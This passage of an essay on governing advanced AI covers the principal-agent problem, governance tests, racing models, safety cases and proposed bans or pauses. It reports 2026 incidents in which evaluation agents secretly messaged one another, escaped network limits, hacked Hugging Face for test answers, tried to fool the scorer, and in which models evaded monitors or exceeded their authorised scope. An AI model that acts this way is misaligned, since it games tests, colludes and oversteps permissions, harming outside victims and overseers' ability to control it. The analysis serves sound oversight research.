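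People direct experts in similar ways in other fields. A judge who knows no engineering hears experts from both sides, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Shareholders who can't read a ledger insist on an audit. A hospital that doesn't pay surgeons by the operation gives them one less reason to recommend unnecessary surgery.

None of these overseers could do the expert's work, but they can all recognise some of its results, find another expert who isn't colluding with the first, and remove the first from the job.

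Ancient Rome used such methods even on people with emergency powers. In Rost's account, the Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months, to preserve the constitution but not change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. He could perhaps have refused to step down, but he would have had to live among Romans who expected him to resign. The arrangement depended on that expectation, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar took the office for life.

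### Principals and agents

Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent who has somewhat different interests and whose conduct the principal can't fully observe.

Suppose an owner hires a manager to run a project. Hard work costs the manager the equivalent of £10,000 in effort and raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent. The owner can't see how hard he works, so she offers a bonus b if the project succeeds. He will work hard only if 0.8b − 10,000 is at least 0.4b, which means b must be at least £25,000. With a £25,000 bonus, she pays an average of £20,000 for £10,000 worth of effort. The extra £10,000 is an agency rent, which the manager gets because the owner can't observe his effort.

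If the project had a 70 per cent chance of success even without hard work, the owner could infer much less about his effort from the result. The bonus would have to be £100,000, and the average rent would rise to £70,000. Perfect monitoring would remove the rent, because she could pay him only for work she saw him do. Large fines for failure would also remove it, if he could afford to pay them.

The economist Robin Hanson used this literature to question a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems gradually gain influence as people delegate more to them. Hanson took the scenario to imply catastrophically large agency rents. He thought anyone who expected AI to differ radically from the many cases economists had studied needed to justify that expectation. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong replied that human agents betray their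 principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument assumes that institutions or rivals could detect and punish a powerful AI's abuses. Armstrong doesn't think people can count on this.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched the literature, consulted economists, and concluded that existing models offer little evidence about AI risk either way. They found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas people who worry about superintelligence fear an action that nobody thought of. The models usually assume that courts will enforce the contract, and their results depend so heavily on details that a finding about sales commissions may not apply to anything else.

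Christiano said his scenario needs only ordinary rents. An employee might earn a normal wage, buy a gun with it and shoot his employer. Economists wouldn't count the shooting as an agency rent, because it happened outside the job. Similarly, AI systems could gain resources through ordinary work and use them against people later.

Carlier and Davidson think new models could help estimate how much AI agents would gain. Harder tasks and poorer monitoring would increase these gains, while competition among AIs that are easy to copy would reduce them. But designers could not use a model to find out whether they had overlooked a catastrophic action, because the economist who builds the model has to list the possible actions first.

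Their argument is weaker where they suggest that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AIs, they would soon realise it and stop using them. One reader objected that people might not notice so quickly, and in 2026 OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing.

Contracts also have gaps, because people usually can't specify what should happen in every contingency. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare such contracts with an AI's objective. If a contract for a crop of peas doesn't mention rotten ones, a court can ask what reasonable traders would have meant. An AI might fill the gap in whatever way best served its written goal.

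Hanson suggested that Carlier and Davidson look for similar cases in the past, and they mention rulers whose own guards killed them. Bodyguards are a better comparison than sales staff because the principal is weaker than the agent and may not survive a betrayal. Many rulers have still died of old age, so weakness alone doesn't make oversight hopeless. But a king knows what tempts his guards and can set some of them to watch the others because they are people like him, which an AI is not.

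### Governing something far more capable

Rost considers the case that economists have mostly left out. He argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. To see what happens without it, he imagines giving a superintelligence a limited public role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew it periodically. He also assumes that the AI tries to do its job, so any failures he finds don't come from bad aims.

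He applies six tests to this arrangement, after trying each of them on an existing institution.

| Test | Question | Existing case | Rost's verdict on the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power over them? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
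| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels can't? | EU parliaments' "yellow card" | Fails, but better design might fix it |
| Resilience | Can everything else survive its failure? | Financial rules after 2008 | Fails, but better design might fix it |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |

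On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. A diligent citizen can work through a judge's 200-page opinion. Better tools might one day show how an AI reached a decision, but they wouldn't help people follow reasoning that was beyond any human mind.

Subsidiarity fails more slowly. A legislature sees that the AI does its first job well and sensibly gives it another. In an emergency the AI exceeds its mandate, and politicians approve afterwards because the results are good. Rost thinks an independent body might prevent this by enforcing the limits of the mandate. He suggests improving resilience by replacing the single AI with several that check one another.

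His most useful finding is about how the checks depend on each other. In a central bank, one strong check makes up for a weak one. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its head and eventually replace him. With a superintelligence, people would have to be able to evaluate its work to assess its reasons, hold it to account or contest its decisions, so losing that ability would remove all three checks at once. Audits and dismissal depend on the same ability, since people can't dismiss an adviser for failures they don't detect.

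Rost's conclusion is partly true by definition, though, because he calls the gap in ability "radical" at the point where overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for these checks to work. Whether a superintelligence would create such a gap in every task remains an open question. People can check a Lean proof however able its author is, and Rost himself suggests confining the AI to areas where people can judge it by results. One objection is that his argument is circular, since tests drawn from democratic theory were bound to reject an incomprehensible ruler. Rost replies that the tests gave mixed results for existing institutions, but in all those cases the overseers could still evaluate what they were overseeing.

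Rost's views on corrigibility and non-domination are also hard to reconcile. He follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with the other, even if it never does. Rost thinks a superintelligence would have this capacity however people designed the institution around it. But he also allows that engineers may make it possible to shut the AI down reliably, and then its capacity wouldn't be uncontrolled. So he shouldn't assume that design can't prevent domination. He could reply that an off switch gives little control to people who don't know when to use it. That is a good reply, but it makes domination another consequence of people's inability to evaluate the AI rather than a separate failure.

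More importantly, the paper is about an AI that already has authority. The regulators who deal with OpenAI or Anthropic today are overseeing people about as clever as they are. Rost's argument doesn't show that such institutions can't guide the development of a superintelligence. They would find it harder if AI did most of the research and wrote most of the safety reports. An inspector would then question managers who might not understand the work either, and who might trust the AI as readily as the radiologists did.

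### Why competition can defeat prudence

Even institutions that understand a danger perfectly may not act on it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why with a simple model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is high, ability matters a lot compared with reducing safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

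Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en),

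and no team then has a reason to change its choice. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
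| No one's ability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More rivals lower each team's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by taking risks. Teams' knowledge of where they stand also raises the risk, because a team that learns it is weak can win only by skimping on safety, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind must do the same to stay ahead.

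Extra rivals can, however, make the race safer when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

Every team in the model already knows exactly how dangerous its own choice is, so better information wouldn't make them safer. Five fierce rivals still run a risk of 60 per cent or more, and to lower it they need less enmity, fewer competitors or an agreement they can rely on. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes how developers might cut corners by spending less on safety research, refusing to wait while others test control methods, and rejecting any method that uses much computing power or makes the AI perform worse.

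The model leaves out governments, lawsuits and customers who avoid dangerous products. It also assumes that whoever finishes first gets everything, while the leading laboratories of 2026 have kept overtaking one another. Its percentages therefore aren't forecasts. But it does complicate the usual demand for openness, because in the model, merely learning how far ahead a rival is can make a laboratory less careful. An Anthropic co-founder defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that publication could help others go faster. The model doesn't examine the effect of knowing what precautions a rival takes, but laboratories could hardly trust an agreement to slow down without that knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

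### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows in unusual detail how one institution handled a danger it had created. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model could hack, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure its full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

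The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached those answers too, but OpenAI's version didn't. The company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

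The same account and OpenAI's technical report make it possible to follow who noticed what:

- On 12 May, an agent left the first message for other agents.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop.
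- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the system they were using. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on 16 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it connected its agents with the breach, told Hugging Face and began shutting down the test.

OpenAI told the public a day later, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), about eight weeks after its own staff first saw the behaviour. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or didn't realise what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI was less prudent than some of the people in it because what they knew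 didn't reach anyone who both understood it and had the authority to stop the test.

OpenAI now expects staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is sensible because it makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the staff seem to have needed a reason to stop. OpenAI also requires monitors that read the model's reasoning during such tests. It says its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody had turned monitoring on for that test. The claim also partly reflects hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

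According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board, and some spent days trying to trick the scorer. Others read the messages, decided that the activity was wrong and left. Rost hopes that several AIs could check one another. In this case some agents did object, but the attack went ahead anyway, and agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another without help.

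OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The sightings in May and the decision of 27 June fell outside that week, which left OpenAI to review its own failure to stop the agents.

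METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and thinks these investigations could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A commenter on the investigation's LessWrong post wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, and thought the law should compel companies to grant it if they wouldn't volunteer. Air travel became safer partly because airlines don't decide which part of a crash's history investigators may examine.

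The harm was limited, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators agreed in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but added that it might be the last warning shot people get.

### Pauses and broken promises

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, moved staff to security and safety, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. These measures were a response to harm that had already happened, even if they also helped to prevent the next accident.

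On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then announced a wider pause on tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI had taken a day to tell the public about its part in the Hugging Face attack, but it didn't disclose the incidents involving government websites until late September. Outsiders can't protect themselves, or judge whether a company has learned anything, until the company tells them what happened.

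OpenAI showed more foresight with GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI acted on a test result before the fault could harm any customer. Its memory of the earlier incidents had presumably taught it to take such results seriously. In November, however, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, despite signs that this model was better at recognising tests and sometimes at evading monitors. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently, but it sets its own threshold for release and can change it.

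Anthropic tried to bind itself in advance with a safety policy that included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The racing model helps explain the change, since a team that stops alone may let a less careful one win. But a promise to pause is most useful when the race is close, and the new policy removes it in that case.

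Anthropic did pause some of its work later that year. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. It then halted external hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic's came after the harm. It shows that a company can pause briefly over a problem of its own without having pledged to do so. Nobody knows whether a company would pause over a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone if a rival were only a month behind.

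### Letting outsiders in

To remedy late and selective disclosure, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that independent evaluators work inside the laboratories instead of arriving after an accident. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator might have learned of the message board in May and asked why nobody had stopped the test.

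Bank examiners already work inside the largest American banks, but they have legal authority, whereas a laboratory that invites evaluators can limit what they see or publish. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show how much such limits can matter. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to annoy it. Evaluators would add foresight if they could take a concern to someone outside the company who has the power to act on it.

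Regulators could also require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. This puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than the regulator. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it could cause one but wouldn't, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Developers could no longer claim that a superintelligence is unable to cause a catastrophe, and it would escape ordinary controls. They would have to rely on the last two arguments, which are the hardest for people to check.

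A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared it had missed serious dangers, largely because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A laboratory that has spent billions on a model and hopes to release it next month is at least as likely to assume its product is safe. Somebody with no stake in the release therefore has to read the safety case and be free to reject it.

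### Rules that bind rivals too

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. President Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It came after a summer of break-ins, so it is largely a correction. Unlike a single company's pledge, it includes several competitors. But a signatory that expects the others to cheat has the same reason to cut corners as before.

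Binding law can change that reason, because a company that breaks it faces penalties. The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt. It applies to companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are based, so a careful European firm doesn't automatically lose to a careless American one. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and it entered into force in 2024. Legislators foresaw that AI would need rules, but not what kind of AI companies would be selling by 2023.

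*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits products whose risks stay fairly stable after release, and that the risks of agents don't. The paper describes a vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run. An improved version, with a second AI as its "CEO", did much better in the company's own offices. But at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, ordered live fish and gave away a games console. An inspector who had approved it after the office trial would have known little about how it would behave at the newspaper.

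Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act relies heavily on industry to write standards and codes of practice, and that regulators check systems only intermittently and struggle to pay for the expertise they need. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some types, August 2028. The Illinois law on AI audits has an 18-month waiting period. These delays give companies and inspectors time to prepare, which is reasonable when what they are preparing for stays the same.

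Laws about products also miss some of what happens before release. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a regulator who waited for it to reach the market would never have inspected it.

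## Does prudence forbid building the system?

Even a regulator who inspected every prototype would have to decide what to do about one that nobody could show to be safe. Superintelligence may present this problem, since possibly no design, series of small steps or institution could assure people that they would be able to oversee it. Some writers conclude that governments should forbid it until scientists agree that it is safe. Others want companies to build less dangerous kinds of AI instead, or to build the same kind more slowly. A few would go ahead anyway, because delay would also lead to deaths.

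### How much assurance an argument can give

When an expert calculates the risk of a disaster, the answer is right only if the calculation is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) expressed this as a formula in *Probing the Improbable*. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Experts usually report only P(X|A), the risk of disaster if their argument is right. Suppose they put it at one in a million, but there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed and a 10 per cent risk of disaster if it is. The risk from a flawed argument is then 0.001 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand, a hundred times the risk they reported. Even if they refined their calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total risk would still be about one in ten thousand.

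Physicists faced this problem during the Second World War. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it wouldn't. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), written by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller a year after the first test, compared the energy that fusion would release at each temperature with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, even if nitrogen reacted far more readily than anyone expected, so the reaction would die out. But the three physicists added that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and called further work "highly desirable".

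Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly said later that the scientists would have stopped if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million. Bethe disputed the story. Still, the formula shows how demanding such a limit would have been. Suppose the calculation, if correct, ruled out ignition completely. With a 0.1 per cent chance that it was wrong, and a 1 per cent chance of ignition if it was, the risk would have been ten in a million. To get the risk down to three in a million, the physicists would have needed to be 99.97 per cent sure of their work.

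Weapons designers were not always that reliable. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would barely react. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

The wartime physicists had a well-tested theory of how hot gases lose energy, so 0.1 per cent may be too pessimistic for them. AI developers have no comparable theory. If they were 90 per cent sure that a safety case was sound, and the risk was 10 per cent if it wasn't, the total risk would be at least 1 per cent, however low the estimate in the safety case. If they had a second argument that was equally likely to be sound, and its flaws were independent of the first one's, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 per cent, and the risk from flawed reasoning would fall to 0.1 per cent.

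The formula also lowers pessimistic estimates. If someone's argument implies a 99 per cent chance of disaster, but she is only 60 per cent sure the argument is sound and would otherwise put the risk at 10 per cent, she should believe the risk is about 63 per cent.

### Prohibition until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that governments would not lift until scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories include Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's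 *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The two conditions guard against different mistakes. A company's experts may share an assumption without noticing it, and a wide range of scientists, some with nothing to gain from the project, is more likely to find it. But scientists have no special authority to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf, even if they have measured it correctly. Whether to accept the risk is a question about the common good, which Aquinas assigns to political prudence, and the public has to have a say in it.

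The first condition is stricter than it looks. Scientists might agree that a careful team *could* build a controllable superintelligence and still doubt that the company attempting it *will*. They might also never agree, just as Hinton and LeCun still disagree about the danger. In that case, the ban would be permanent in practice. Its defenders can reply that a permanent ban is right if nobody can ever show that the system is safe, but this assumes that we would lose relatively little by not having the system.

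Yudkowsky and Soares want a stricter regime. They believe that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die, and nobody will get a second try. Their book proposes an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor any cluster of more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. A university department can own that many. They set the limit so low because nobody knows how little computing power a dangerous system would need, and nobody could correct a limit that proved too high.

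This is consistent if one accepts their estimate of the danger. Someone who put the risk at 5 per cent might still support a ban on superintelligence but think that inspecting university departments goes too far. So the case for a ban doesn't depend on being nearly certain of disaster, though the case for very intrusive enforcement might.

### Building powerful tools instead

Much of the harm from a ban would come from the cures and inventions that people went without. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks people could have most of these despite a ban. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues that this combination makes a system uncontrollable. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, his term for systems that lack at least one of the three. For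 example, a program that predicts how proteins fold is highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that answers questions on any subject but waits for instructions is general but not autonomous.

He proposes four measures to keep developers on that side of the line:

- Governments would require companies to measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- They would cap both amounts, partly through security features in the chips. Few companies can make such chips, so inspectors would know where to look.
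- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning that they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection.
- The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed them.

Aguirre would let humanity choose to build more powerful systems later, once it has the science and institutions for them, so his plan would use the time a prohibition provides.

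The plan's main weakness is that people can easily turn a tool into an agent. A programmer who has a very capable question-answering system can write a loop that asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. Companies have strong reasons to do so, because customers pay for finished work. In early 2025, Aguirre observed that the industry was already calling that year "the year of the agent".

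Regulators would also have to keep lowering any cap on computing power. If better methods let developers do twice as much each year with the same chips, a fixed cap would permit 32 times as much after five years. Companies that had planned around the old cap would oppose each reduction. Even so, an imperfect cap could slow developers down, and people could usually still change course after mistakes with tools.

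### Slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) rejects a halt but wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage only because they weren't very capable. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

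He calls his goal "pacing the frontier", which is also the title of an open letter he links to. Once independent evaluators were working inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would help where competition law hinders this. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

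Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if used well.

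Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In November he also set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

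Under that promise, Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, but not necessarily if it couldn't tell, which is a prudent developer's most likely situation. The company would also have a very large financial interest in the answer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that good engineering solves most of the safety problems of today's systems but doubts that it would be enough for superintelligence. More time would help only if someone outside the companies could then refuse them permission to proceed.

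On 15 May 2026, the pope signed an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the age of AI, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He signed it exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with the effects of industrialisation on workers.

*Antiqua et Nova*, an earlier document by two Vatican departments, compares AI with human intelligence. It says that AI can reach solutions its programmers didn't foresee, which raises questions about who is responsible for them. It cites Aquinas on intellect and reason, and holds that AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment. On this view, developers can't pass the decision about superintelligence to a machine, however well it calculates.

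In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, wants verified scientific consensus and clear public consent before anyone builds superintelligence. These are nearly the same as the Statement's two conditions. He also wants binding treaties with independent oversight. He bases part of his case on the claim that human intelligence is a quality of the soul. One reader replied that even if people have souls and machines don't, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so nobody can use the difference to predict how capable or dangerous a machine might become. But Benanti's conditions don't depend on the claim about the soul, since an atheist could insist on the same consensus and consent.

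### Would delay also delay the solution?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks none of this restraint is necessary. His *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) replies to Bostrom's worry that humanity has no way to control a superintelligence. Agar begins by separating two claims that he thinks Bostrom conflates. One is that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that decided to exterminate them. The other is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that makes this decision. Bostrom's thought experiments, in which the machine defeats every safeguard, support only the first claim.

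Agar then distinguishes unsolved problems that planners can reasonably expect to be solved from those they can't. In 2016 nobody could make a battery that would drive a car 600 kilometres, but engineers knew roughly where the solution would come from. (Several electric cars now travel that far.) By contrast, nobody should build a cage for a live *Tyrannosaurus* in the expectation that someone will invent time travel. Agar places the control of superintelligence in the first group because he expects the solution to come from progress in AI itself, which means that delaying that progress would delay the solution.

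He expects the first autonomous AIs to be clumsy. A cleaning robot might start ramming people, or a cancer-research system might form the goal of causing cancer, but neither would be good at complicated plans, so people would notice and correct the fault. They could keep correcting the system as it matured, as parents do with a child.

Events have partly supported Agar, since the agents of 2026 failed visibly before any of them could do irreparable harm. But he assumed that programmers would rewrite "any offending lines of code", whereas today's models consist mostly of huge sets of learned numbers that nobody can edit that way. He also expected communities of AIs to restrain their unfriendly members, but at OpenAI about 700 agents joined the attack. The comparison with batteries also fails at an important point. Engineers knew whether they were making progress because they could measure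 a car's range on any road, but a model that recognises tests can make its overseers believe in progress they haven't made.

Agar's claim about delay is strongest when researchers have no suitable systems to study. Amodei makes a similar point about 2023. But once such systems exist, researchers can learn from them for years while nobody builds anything more capable. Delay then no longer postpones the solution, and going faster may leave researchers studying models that developers have already replaced.

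Agar accepts that some risk of extinction would remain, and he defends taking that risk by comparing it to a morning jog. Jogging slightly raises the immediate chance of a heart attack but is still worthwhile for most healthy people, though the jogger chooses the risk for himself. Agar's main example of a benefit, a machine-learning system that looks for patterns in cancer data, also fits Aguirre's plan better than his own. He says that many of the benefits come from AI that solves complex problems rather than from attempts to build conscious robots.

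### Bostrom's case for risky surgery

Bostrom, whose book Agar was criticising, has since offered a stronger argument for going ahead. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary mortality. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). He assumes that a superintelligence that went well could cure diseases and greatly extend life.

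His models take what philosophers call a person-affecting stance, which here means that they count only the interests of people who already exist. They allow for several complications:

- Safety research lowers the risk as time passes.
- People may care less about benefits that arrive later.
- Life after a successful transition might be much better than life now.
- Each extra year of life may add less value than the one before.
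- People may give extra weight to those who are worst off, which favours an earlier date.

Bostrom concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how building the system could lengthen lives on average, even if it might kill everyone. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,000. If the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is p, people would live another 1,000 × (1 − p) years on average if the system were built. This is more than 40 as long as p is below 96 per cent.

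But that compares building it now with never building it, and people could also build it later. Suppose a fraction m of them die each year, and a year of safety research lowers the risk by d. Leaving out the value of the year itself, waiting is better if

(1 − m)(1 − p + d) > 1 − p.

About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If the risk is now 20 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as research in that year lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Research may lower the risk fastest when a nearly finished system is available to study. This helps to explain why Bostrom often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

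The answer depends heavily on the death rate. If ordinary medicine cut deaths to a fifth of their present level, waiting would be worthwhile even if the yearly improvement were only 0.12 points. Bostrom accepts that the prospect of such medicine could make the best date considerably later.

It is even more sensitive to whose lives count. Suppose that a catastrophe would prevent 100 billion future people from being born. If their lives count equally with those of the 8 billion alive today, waiting a year is worthwhile for an improvement of about 0.04 points. Jonas, who wanted every action to be compatible with the permanence of human life, would probably not let the present generation risk that permanence to live longer.

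In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that the paper leaves out important factors, including the impersonal perspective, on which reducing the risk of extinction is the main aim. In a LessWrong comment on the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. The paper is therefore about prudence in something close to the modern, self-interested sense. It shows that people who cared only about those now living might reasonably accept a large risk if the promised benefits were real, but not that a government responsible for the common good should.

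In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life. Whoever builds a superintelligence makes that choice for everybody, including the young and healthy, who have less to gain from haste than the old and ill.

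### When both choices are risky

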